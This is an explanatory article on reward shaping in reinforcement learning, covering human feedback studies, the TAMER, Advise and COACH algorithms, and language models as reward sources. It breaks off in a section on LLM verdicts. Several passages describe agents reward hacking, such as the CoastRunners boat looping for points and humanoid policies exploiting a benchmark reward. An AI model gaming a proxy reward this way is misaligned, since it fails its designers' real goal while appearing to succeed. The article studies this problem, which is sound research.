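# Biased human feedback, misaligned rewards, and whether language models can replace people in reward shaping

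## Rewards, reward shaping and the people who supply them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and the rule that produces it is called the reward function. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play video games, control simulated robots and drive simulated cars, and companies use a version of it to make chatbots more helpful. In the basic setting the agent gets no instructions besides the reward, so whoever supplies the reward decides what the agent learns. For many tasks this is a person, either a programmer who writes the reward function or a teacher who watches the agent and marks its behaviour.

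A delivery robot in a corridor, three tiles from a door, illustrates the basic terms. The tile the robot stands on is its state. Its actions are a step forward and a step back. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, such as "always step forward". The reward function gives 10 points for reaching the door, which ends the run, and nothing otherwise. The robot tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight to the door gets its 10 points on the third step, two steps after the first, so its return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. A robot that first steps forward and back arrives two steps later, and its return is about 6.6.

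Many learning algorithms also estimate two quantities derived from the return. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it keeps to its current policy. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the agent's current average behaviour in the same state. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, write the advantage as A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of state s and Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in that state.

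### Why designers add reward, and how it goes wrong

A robot that has learned nothing yet moves at random, and until it happens to reach the door, every run returns zero and gives it nothing to learn from. This hardly matters when the door is three tiles away, but it can prevent learning altogether when the robot has to search a whole building. Researchers call such a reward sparse. Zhang and colleagues give the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that gives points so rarely that it became one of the hardest tests in the field. Delayed rewards cause a related difficulty. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that much of what makes a car journey good or bad comes at its end. After minutes or hours of driving, it is hard to tell which of the many small decisions led to the result.

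The usual remedy is reward shaping: the designer adds a second reward to the task's own, so that the agent hears something useful along the way. In symbols,

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + F_t$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward at step t, $F_t$ is the added reward, and $\tilde r_t$ is the sum from which the agent learns. In the classical setup, which Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, lays out, the agent trains on the sum but the designer still judges it on the task reward alone. The hope is that whatever does well on the first also does well on the second.

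Sometimes it doesn't. Give the corridor robot 1 extra point for every step forward and nothing for a step back. The straight walk now returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 11 = 10.8, no other policy beats it, and the robot gets a hint from its very first step. Now raise the bonus to 3 points. The straight walk returns 16.2. But a robot that goes up to the last tile before the door, and then shuffles back and forth for ever, returns 17.2. The best policy under the shaped reward never delivers anything. Such a loop, which brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain in reward, is a positive cycle, and real experiments have produced them. Bahrpeyma recalls a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 that got a bonus for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus. (One kind of added reward, potential-based shaping, pays the discounted difference between the scores of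 successive states, and this makes such loops unprofitable.)

The best-known case of an agent going round in circles comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which most players understand the aim to be finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company's researchers trained on the score, assuming it would reflect the aim of the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and kept knocking over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way along the track and never finished the race, the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

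This episode illustrates several terms used throughout the field. The true objective, which is what the designers wanted from the agent, was a finished race. The score was a proxy reward, which stands in for the true objective but matches it imperfectly. Reward misalignment is the mismatch between the two. The agent's behaviour was reward hacking, which means earning a high proxy reward while failing the true objective. The learning algorithm worked correctly, since it searched for a high score and found a higher one than racing could give.

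Whether CoastRunners is a case of reward shaping depends on how one interprets its targets. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat them as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That fits their apparent purpose, which is to draw players along the course. But the agent's reward consisted entirely of this proxy, with no separate reward for finishing, so the targets had no sound task reward to supplement.

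The problem persists a decade later. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a large language model (LLM) writes reward code for a simulated robot, then revises it based on how the trained robot performs. On a humanoid robot's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75 percent on the reward that ships with the benchmark. Two of the paper's authors watched the results and rated all nine unnatural. Two raters are very few, but policies scripted by hand to hop facing backwards or rock in place reached comparable scores. The fault therefore lay in the benchmark's own reward rather than in an oddity of training.

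*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a tradeoff between rewards that are easy to learn from but poorly aligned and rewards that are well aligned but too sparse to learn from. One reason for this tradeoff, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), is that each shaping term gives the policy one more thing to exploit, so a sparse reward is harder to hack.

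### What people supply

Programmers build their own judgement into the reward functions they write. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 included shaping terms in the reward. These terms encouraged staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles, not changing lanes, or even steering straight at all times. Each is a rule of thumb about driving that would be bad in some traffic. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, also penalises moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Designers mostly develop reward functions by writing a version, training an agent, watching it and adjusting the numbers, a procedure jokingly called "graduate student descent".

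A teacher who can't program can still watch the agent and score what it does, usually by pressing a button. This is called evaluative feedback, and it requires less skill than a demonstration. Zhang and colleagues compare the teacher to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete without being able to perform as well. In one system they describe, each press gave the agent +0.5 or −0.5, no press counted as 0, and the agent treated these numbers as its reward. It learned useful policies when the teacher was consistent and worse ones when the teacher was not. Other systems interpret the same press differently, for example as an estimate of how well the agent will do from then on, or as the advantage of its latest action. An algorithm that assumes the wrong meaning may fail to learn from sensible feedback.

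The third common form is preference feedback, in which the teacher sees two behaviours and picks the better one. It has become so common that people often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean only learning from preferences, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) work with six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations of the task, corrections that turn a flawed attempt into a better one, descriptions that attach a score to a kind of situation, and preferences between two such descriptions.

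### How a reward model learns from comparisons

An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and no person can give feedback on all of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by training a reward model, a learned function that predicts the person's feedback and supplies reward in their place. Three processes run in parallel. The agent acts and learns from the reward model's current output. The system takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and shows each pair to a person, who picks one clip, calls a tie or declines to compare them. The system also trains the reward model to fit all the answers so far, and the agent continues learning from the updated version.

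Collecting the feedback took little human time. The hired contractors needed three to five seconds for an average answer and between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task, and they judged less than 1 percent of what the agent did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which it is not obvious how to write a reward function by hand.

To get from "clip A is better" to a number, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the same one. Statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model, and in reinforcement learning it often goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality. In the form that Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use, the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

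$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two clips under the reward function the person is assumed to have in mind. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person's choices follow that function. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the higher-reward clip approaches 1.

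Suppose clip A is worth 3 and clip B is worth 1. With β = 1, the person picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. With β = 0.1, the exponent becomes −0.2 and the probability falls to 0.55, barely better than chance.

Training uses the formula to estimate the unknown rewards from the recorded choices. The reward model adjusts its estimates of r until those choices become as probable as possible. Formally, it minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. The assumed β strongly affects how much a mistaken choice counts against the true rewards. Suppose the person marks B, the worse clip, by mistake. Under β = 1, the true rewards gave that answer a 12 percent chance, so the mistake is strong evidence against them. Under β = 0.1, they gave it a 45 percent chance, so the mistake is very weak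 evidence. Ghosal and colleagues note that earlier work often leaves β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, and they find that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it.

The formula also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward between the clips grows, but tired or distracted people sometimes get even obvious choices wrong. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, however large the gap.

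Both devices deal with occasional mistakes. A teacher who steadily prefers fast, risky driving poses a different problem, because that teacher's answers may be very consistent. A reward model can then fit them very well and learn the preference for risk too.

### Is a language model's feedback better?

Nazir and Banerjee (2025) argue in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL* that human feedback is costly, inconsistent and affected by personal bias, and that a reward model trained on it inherits the bias and may amplify it. They propose using an off-the-shelf language model either to supply the added reward directly or to check the human feedback for bias.

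A language model can do each of the jobs just described. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), a study of simulated driving, the model scores every driving decision from 0 to 10 for safety and efficiency, and a term computed from that score is added to the simulator's own reward. This is the shaped-reward equation with a model in place of the teacher. *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) uses a model to supply the reward based on its prompt, without a large set of demonstrations or comparisons. In other systems, the model writes the reward code. An LLM costs less than a person in any of these roles and doesn't get bored.

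A language model's judgements may still be poor. Nazir and Banerjee accept that language models pick up biases from their training text, but argue that these biases tend to be systematic and can therefore be audited, whereas people's judgements vary from day to day. This argument has some merit, but random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, while a systematic error stays in the reward, where the agent can exploit it. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024) points out that different models give wrong feedback at different rates, and so produce rewards of different quality.

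Human feedback can be flawed, and researchers disagree about whether a language model's is better. Some would keep people as the source of reward because, they argue, much of the trouble comes from algorithms that misinterpret teachers' feedback. Others would replace people with language models, whose feedback is cheaper, more consistent and, they argue, at least as good. A third group would combine the two, using the model to detect bias in the human feedback and people to supply information about the task that the model lacks. The most sceptical hold that any supplied reward, whether from a person or a model, is a proxy that an agent can learn to exploit, and that neither should be the final measure of whether the agent does what its designers wanted.

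## The case for keeping human feedback: people send messages that learners misread

People who teach learning agents often look inconsistent. They praise an agent that has achieved nothing, or scold it for a step they praised ten minutes earlier. Nazir and Banerjee count this inconsistency against human feedback. But earlier researchers, mostly in robotics and psychology, concluded that much of the apparent inconsistency is information, which becomes noise only when a learning algorithm uses the wrong model of what the teacher meant. If so, the problem can be fixed by changing the algorithm, without replacing the teacher.

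The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers let untrained people teach, then compared their teaching with the kind of feedback a reinforcement learning algorithm is designed to use. Most of these experiments are small and use toy tasks, but their findings agree on many points.

### Rewards for actions not yet taken

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven, in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. Participants could teach Sophie only by sending rewards between −1 and +1, which they could do at any moment by dragging the mouse up or down. They could also click on an object to mark a reward as being about that object. The learning algorithm ignored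 the mark and treated every message as an ordinary reward for the current state of the kitchen.

The instructions called these messages feedback, which should concern past actions, but many participants used them to suggest what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 praised an empty bowl or tray sitting on the shelf. Since that is no achievement, the praise makes sense only as a hint to pick the object up. For eight people, fewer than half of the rewards attached to an object concerned the one Sophie had last used. In interviews, many said they had tried to steer the robot this way, and some added that it didn't seem to work. It couldn't have worked, because the algorithm had no way to represent a suggestion and instead assigned value to a kitchen with an empty bowl on the shelf.

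The participants also praised far more than they scolded, with 69.8 percent of all rewards being positive. Sophie's improvement can't explain this, since most people already gave more praise than scolding in the first quarter of training, when the robot was mostly failing. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were trying to encourage Sophie, or that they gave up on scolding because the robot showed no immediate reaction to it. Despite the misreadings, all but one of the 18 participants managed to teach the task.

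### Praise for every right step, and the loop it creates

A teacher may intend a reward as something the learner should collect as often as possible, or as a comment meaning "that was correct", from which the learner should work out what the teacher wants. In a task with a single choice, the learner should act the same way under either interpretation. The two call for different behavior once the learner can go back and earn the same reward again.

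In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested this difference by recruiting 39 people online to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Each of 24 trials showed a different dog taking one step, and together the trials covered every possible step on the small grid. After each step, the participant gave feedback with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats. The researchers coded this feedback from −1 to +1, then added up each person's scores along a loop that goes up the path, leaves it through the garden and returns to the start. Someone who expects dogs to collect rewards should avoid giving this loop a positive total, but 36 of the 39 people gave it one, with an average of +1.20.

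The loop would be harmless if the participants thought that dogs don't look ahead, so the researchers asked whether a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises, or nothing at all. Ninety-two percent said the dog would choose the scoldings and praises.

That sequence is the loop as a dog near the end of the path would meet it: two steps into the garden, then four correct steps back to where it started. Let a scolding be −0.5, a praise +0.5 and the discount factor γ = 0.95. One lap is worth

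$$-0.5\,(1+\gamma) + 0.5\,(\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4+\gamma^5) = -0.975 + 1.674 = 0.699$$

Every further lap starts six steps later, so it is worth γ⁶ = 0.735 times the one before. Repeated for ever, the loop returns

$$\frac{0.699}{1-0.735} \approx 2.64$$

Walking into the house ends the run and earns at most 1, the top of the scale, so a dog that maximises reward will never go in.

The result depends heavily on the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 the same loop is worth 0.945, slightly less than the reward at the door, so the dog goes in. Below about 0.79 the loop has negative value because the scoldings come first. Sophie's algorithm used 0.75. As γ approaches 1, the value of the loop grows without limit and eventually exceeds any fixed reward at the door. The teacher could fix the problem by praising only arrival at the house, or by making each scolding at least twice as strong as a praise.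 Potential-based shaping would also remove the loop, but people don't compute it when they give feedback by pressing a button.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. The researchers had scripted the dog to move at random at first, improve, walk the path perfectly on days six and seven, and take the loop on day eight. Participants followed its progress well, and their ratings of its ability correlated at 0.93 with the script. Still, 24 of the 37 gave the loop a net positive reward, and the average was +0.67. This setting is closer to real teaching, and the effect was weaker in it. Because the dog was scripted, participants also couldn't see the consequences of their feedback. They might well have stopped praising the dog if they had watched it circle the garden for ten minutes. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments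 as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, therefore had participants teach live algorithms, some that maximised the feedback and some that treated it as a signal. Across all their experiments, people remained strongly biased towards using rewards as signals.

In the 2015 data, 17 of the 39 participants commented on actions, praising correct steps and punishing wrong ones. But another 17 praised the dog for being in a permitted place, even when it was walking along the path away from the house. Only one person gave feedback suited to a reward maximiser. Praising the dog for its location makes the loop problem worse, because the dog can collect praise just by pacing up and down the path. It also counts against the theory that praise means "that was correct", since a learner built on that theory would treat walking away from the house as correct.

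*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) examined how much such loops harm a learning agent. The researchers first reviewed 46 people who had trained agents in earlier studies. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward in total, and the other had given equal amounts. The 46 included eight people whose agents played *Tetris* so badly that they couldn't clear ten lines in a game. The researchers then took reward models fitted to the feedback of 19 trainers in Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and used them to train new agents with different discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. At 0.99, 18 did. The failing agents generally collected more predicted human reward than the successful ones, and each of the five that the researchers watched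 was repeating a loop.

Those 19 people had taught a short-sighted agent and may have adapted their feedback to it. So 42 new people taught a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares, and each person's agent used one of five values of the discount factor γ. Success again fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained a positive cycle. Even among people who punished more than they praised, half created such a cycle.

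One remedy is a low discount factor (γ). Knox and Stone noticed that researchers working with human reward had been choosing unusually low ones for years, apparently without anyone remarking on the pattern. The other remedy is to send the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal. Normally the goal ends the run and the agent receives no more praise, so an agent that maximises reward is in effect penalised for succeeding. When Knox and Stone let the agent continue, agents with high discount factors did about as well as those with low ones. The agents with high discount factors had also learned something about the goal itself, because after the researchers blocked the best route, 9 of 19 successfully trained agents at γ = 0.99 found another way to reach it, and no agent with γ below 0.9 did.

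This second remedy may not scale. It worked with a program that recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step. With a program that mostly updated squares near the robot, as larger problems would require, the average number of steps before the robot first reached the goal rose from 93 to 272.

### The same step, praised and then scolded

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that teachers don't give each action a fixed score. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and scripted its first two attempts to match. A bad dog cut straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the best route.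 On the third attempt, every dog took the alright dog's route.

The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that third attempt, on a scale from −50 to 50. The mean was +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. The step was identical in all three groups, but people praised or punished it depending on what they had seen the dog do before. Fatigue could explain why earlier studies found that teachers give less feedback as training goes on, but it doesn't explain a change from praise to punishment.

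MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this feedback resembles the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). Suppose the first steps of the bad, alright and best routes are worth 1, 2 and 3. If a dog nearly always takes the bad route, the state is worth about 1, so the alright step has an advantage of about +1. If the dog nearly always takes the best route, the state is worth about 3, and the same step has an advantage of about −1. The advantage also explains why praise might fade. As the dog learns to choose the best step every time, V rises until it equals Q for that step, and the advantage falls to zero.

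The advantage doesn't match people's feedback perfectly. A dog that always takes the alright route is doing what it usually does, so the advantage of its first step is zero. Participants gave it −18.3, which is significantly below zero. That was harsher than what they gave the dog that had got worse, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the paper doesn't report how many people took part. Perhaps teachers compare an action with the behaviour they hope for as well as the behaviour they have seen. The experiment establishes that feedback depends on the learner's current policy, and the advantage is a useful approximation of that feedback.

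### How three algorithms interpret a press of the button

Several algorithms treat feedback as a comment. Three of them, TAMER, Advise and COACH, make different assumptions about what the comment means.

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, assumes that each press scores the action just taken. As Knox and Stone describe it, TAMER first divides the press among the agent's most recent actions, weighting each by how likely it is that the person was reacting to it. It then fits a reward model to the resulting scores. Finally, the agent picks the action with the highest predicted feedback and ignores feedback it might earn later. This amounts to setting γ = 0, so the agent has no incentive to repeat a positive cycle. However, the teacher has to micromanage, because the reward model captures what to do in each situation but not the goal. If a route is blocked,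 the agent gets stuck.

Advise assumes that each press is a vote on whether an action is the best one. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, give it a number C, the probability that a label from this teacher is correct. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels an action has received, the probability that the action is a good one is

$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

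With C = 0.7, three "right" labels and one "wrong" label give Δ = 2 and P = 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84. The agent also learns from the task's own reward, which gives it a second probability for each action, and it multiplies the two. Suppose that second probability is 0.6 for stepping back and 0.4 for stepping forward. The labels above are for stepping forward, and stepping back has no labels, which counts as 0.5. The products are 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.34 for stepping forward and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for stepping back, so the agent now slightly favours stepping forward. This use of feedback is called policy shaping because it changes how the agent chooses actions without changing the reward.

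Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with ordinary reward shaping, which turned each label into a positive or negative reward, using a simulated teacher in small versions of *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*. They scored each method on a scale where 0 matches an agent without a teacher. In *Pac-Man*, with a correct label after every action, Advise scored 0.77 and reward shaping 0.54. When only 55 percent of labels were correct, Advise performed about as well as an agent without a teacher (−0.01), while reward shaping performed much worse (−0.47). With labels on half the actions and 80 percent of them correct, reward shaping scored slightly higher than Advise in *Pac-Man* (0.17 to 0.13) but lower in *Frogger* (0.05 to 0.22). The comparison somewhat favours Advise because it was given the true value of C, while reward shaping used settings from the case with perfect feedback.

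Real teachers did better than simulated ones. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), had 26 people judge recorded *Pac-Man* games and compared their labels with those from a program that knew one winning strategy. With C set to 0.7, agents averaged 462 points on one board with human labels, 444 with the program's and 426 with no teacher. On a harder board the figures were 413, 372 and 354. The program had marked good moves as wrong because they belonged to a different winning strategy, whereas people recognised several ways to win. Cruz, Magg and colleagues, in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), used no human teachers but similarly found that an artificial agent with experience of two routes through a cleaning task gave better advice than a specialist in the shorter route, although the specialist scored higher.

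COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on their dog experiment, assumes that the press measures the advantage. It doesn't model the teacher's rewards at all. After each press it changes the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Here θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, π(s,a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, f is the feedback, and α sets the size of the change. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

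COACH uses the advantage for mathematical as well as psychological reasons. A standard result in reinforcement learning shows that this update improves the agent's expected return if f averages out to Q(s,a) minus any amount that is the same for all actions in the state. Subtracting V(s) gives the advantage. Ordinary algorithms of this type estimate it with a separate component, the critic, which the person replaces in COACH. If a teacher adds the same amount of encouragement to every action in a state, it does no harm because it cancels out on average. The guarantee covers only a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves, and it holds only for teachers whose feedback has this form.

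On a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three and failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. One constructed example shows why. The trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball with a burst of rapid rewards, then to drive towards a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it drove off. TAMER averaged this small reward with the earlier large ones, so its estimate for staying still fell below its estimate for driving. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the action. One trainer, a co-author of the paper, did all the training for the comparison and used techniques that suit COACH.

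Set against the habits that the experiments recorded, the three algorithms fare as follows.

| What teachers do | TAMER | Advise | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise every right step, which creates positive cycles | Copes: ignores later feedback | Copes: never sums feedback | Copes: never sums feedback |
| Praise more than they scold | Copes if the right action still gets the most praise | Counts praise for a wrong action as an error | Copes if the surplus is equal for all actions |
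| Give weaker praise as the agent improves | Can unlearn | Copes: only the sign counts | Copes |
| Praise a middling step, then scold it later | Adjusts slowly | The labels cancel out | Copes |
| React late | Spreads feedback over recent actions | No remedy | Applies feedback to an earlier action |
| Reward an action not yet taken | Misreads | Misreads | Misreads |
| Reward a permitted place, whatever the action | Misreads | Misreads | Misreads |

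The last two rows matter because 15 of Sophie's 18 teachers and 17 of the 39 dog trainers had these habits. A better interface may help more than a better formula with some of these habits. Cederborg and colleagues cite a later experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, in which a separate button for encouragement made people less likely to use the reward to encourage, and the agent learned better as a result. They also mention an algorithm that can use feedback meant for future actions. None of these studies offers a remedy for teachers who reward places.

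### Feedback that comes late, or not at all

A person's feedback typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it refers to. In that time the wheeled robot made between 6 and 24 further decisions. COACH credited each press to the action six steps earlier and gave some of the credit to the actions before that one. TAMER spread the press evenly over the whole interval. The version of Advise that Griffith and colleagues tested had no such mechanism, and didn't need one because its simulated teacher responded without delay.

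Delay may also explain why people seem to be better at telling an agent what to do than at judging what it did. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022), two groups of ten people with no background in machine learning helped an agent in Mountain Car. One group approved or disapproved of the agent's last action, and the other recommended left or right for the next. Participants had half a second to respond at each step. Measured against the known best policy, the recommendations were almost twice as accurate as the evaluations, and the group making them gave advice on more than twice as many steps.

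The researchers think recommendations were more accurate because a late one is usually still correct, since the car should keep accelerating in one direction for many steps. A late evaluation lands on a different action, because an untrained agent's actions change almost at random. This explanation fits the finding that recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. If they are right, part of the accuracy gap comes from the task and its speed, and would shrink in a slower game. The accuracy measure also puts evaluators at a disadvantage, because it counts praise for an imperfect action as an error even when the person is rewarding an improvement on the last one, as the dog trainers did.

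Silence is harder to interpret than delay. The *Pac-Man* judges were silent about 30 percent of the time. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms that interpret a lack of feedback according to the trainer's strategy. In Cederborg and colleagues' data, counting silence as approval improved learning, even when people had just been told that Pac-Man would take silence as disapproval. The improvement may reflect the videos rather than what people mean by silence. The recorded games were much better than random play, so labelling every recorded action "good" also worked better than labelling every one "bad". Telling people that silence meant approval made their feedback worse, lowering scores to 447 and 371 points on the two boards, about the same as with the program.

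### Whether praise fades or grows

The studies differ on how feedback changes during training. Thomaz and colleagues expected it to decline, but Sophie's teachers increased their rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, and by the third quarter many gave about one reward for every action. In interviews, they said they had sent more messages because they realised the messages were helping. The dog trainers' rewards for correct steps, by contrast, shrank from day three to day eight, though they stayed positive.

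These studies measured different things. The dog trainers had to respond to every step, so only the size of their rewards could change, whereas Sophie's teachers chose when to respond, so the number could change too. The dog also improved steadily and then performed perfectly, which gives a teacher reason to ease off, while Sophie improved in sudden jumps, usually after a failure and a restart. People may well reward more often once they see that it works and less strongly once the learner has learned the task. Some researchers have added a correction to their algorithms for the human tendency to give less feedback over time, which would have adjusted for Sophie's teachers in the wrong direction.

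Even the bias towards praise depends on the learner. In Knox and Stone's grid, every trainer of a fully short-sighted agent gave mostly positive reward, but at discount factors of 0.99 and above, most trainers gave mostly negative reward. This is partly because trainers adapt to the agent. One participant said the reward key seemed to do nothing and only the punishment key had an effect. Feedback that people gave to one agent may therefore be unreliable for training another.

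### What recent user studies add

If teachers respond to how an agent behaves, they might also respond to how it looks. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in its place. A tablet on the robot displayed either a cute face, with large eyes set low, or a plainer one. Half of the recordings were clear failures. Participants gave the cute robot 2.65 positive responses for each negative one, compared with 1.71 for the plain robot. The difference is suggestive at best, because with so few people it is not statistically significant (p = 0.061, one-sided test). If it holds up, it counts against the message theory, since a face carries no information about whether the toy reached its place.

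Eggers and colleagues also modified TAMER so that it randomly turns praise into blame for teachers who keep praising bad actions. The modified version uses the environment's reward to decide which actions are bad. This is a serious limitation, because people usually supply feedback when no such reward exists or when nobody trusts it.

Other recent work looks for information in parts of the teacher's behaviour that algorithms discard. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) examined whether people correct a robot differently depending on how skilled it is and how clearly its movements show its goal. According to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), when a person steps in shows how much error they will tolerate, and a robot can use this to infer the goal earlier. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm explains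 which features of the task need attention before the person demonstrates a correction. The hypothesis is that people give more useful demonstrations after such an explanation than after watching the robot's behaviour. The study tested this with people because a simulated teacher can't show whether real users can turn an explanation into a better demonstration.

People's ratings also vary in ways that simulated ratings don't. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people sorted clips of simulated robots into rating classes. They used the classes very unevenly, some putting a single clip in a class, and they often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same score under the task's own reward. The paper interprets this variation as a sign of preferences that the task's reward leaves out, which would support keeping human feedback. But careless rating would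 produce the same pattern, and an apparently mistaken choice between two clips is ambiguous in the same way. Having the same people rate the same clips again a week later would help distinguish preferences from carelessness, since ratings that reflect a preference should be more likely to recur.

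## The case for replacing people with a language model

Every remedy for misread feedback still needs a human teacher who is present, attentive and willing to continue. Supporters of replacement would rather use a language model, which doesn't tire, costs little per judgement, applies the same written standard to every case, and draws on a great deal of text about ordinary tasks.

Cost is the easiest of these claims to check. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model makes the comparisons that people would otherwise make. They estimated the price of one comparison between two summaries of an online post. The prompt averaged 830 tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill for language models) and the model's written reasoning another 61. At 2023 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4, with every comparison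 run twice, the cost in dollars is

$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{0.06}{1000}\right) = 0.057$$

A human annotator reads 304 words for the same comparison, which costs 67 cents at Google's rates. Labeling all 92,000 comparisons in the dataset would therefore cost roughly 5,000 dollars with the model and 62,000 with human annotators. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the model. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) also recommends AI feedback where human labels are scarce, costly or inconsistent.

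The annotators of the summary dataset were also inconsistent, agreeing with one another only 73 to 77 percent of the time. A model run without randomness should give the same answer to the same prompt. The prompt can contain the full rating instructions, so changing the standard means editing those instructions and running the labelling again. However, a model's answer can depend on the order in which the summaries appear. The largest model that Lee and colleagues used picked the same position in 18 percent of pairs even after they swapped the two summaries, so they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the answers.

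*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that has to open a locked door. When the agent first finds a key, it doesn't know that keys are useful and must discover this by trial and error. A language model trained on text from the internet already has that information.

People may not be especially good at writing rewards either. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 percent said their rewards were suboptimal.

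### Asking the model for a verdict

The simplest method is to ask a language model whether the agent did well. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, the user describes the behaviour they want or gives a few examples of it. The agent then plays one episode, a complete run of the task, and a short program turns the episode into text. The prompt for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, contains a description of the task, the user's description or examples, the text of the episode, and a question asking whether the behaviour fits. A second program converts the answer into a reward of 1 or 0, which the agent learns from as it would from any other reward.

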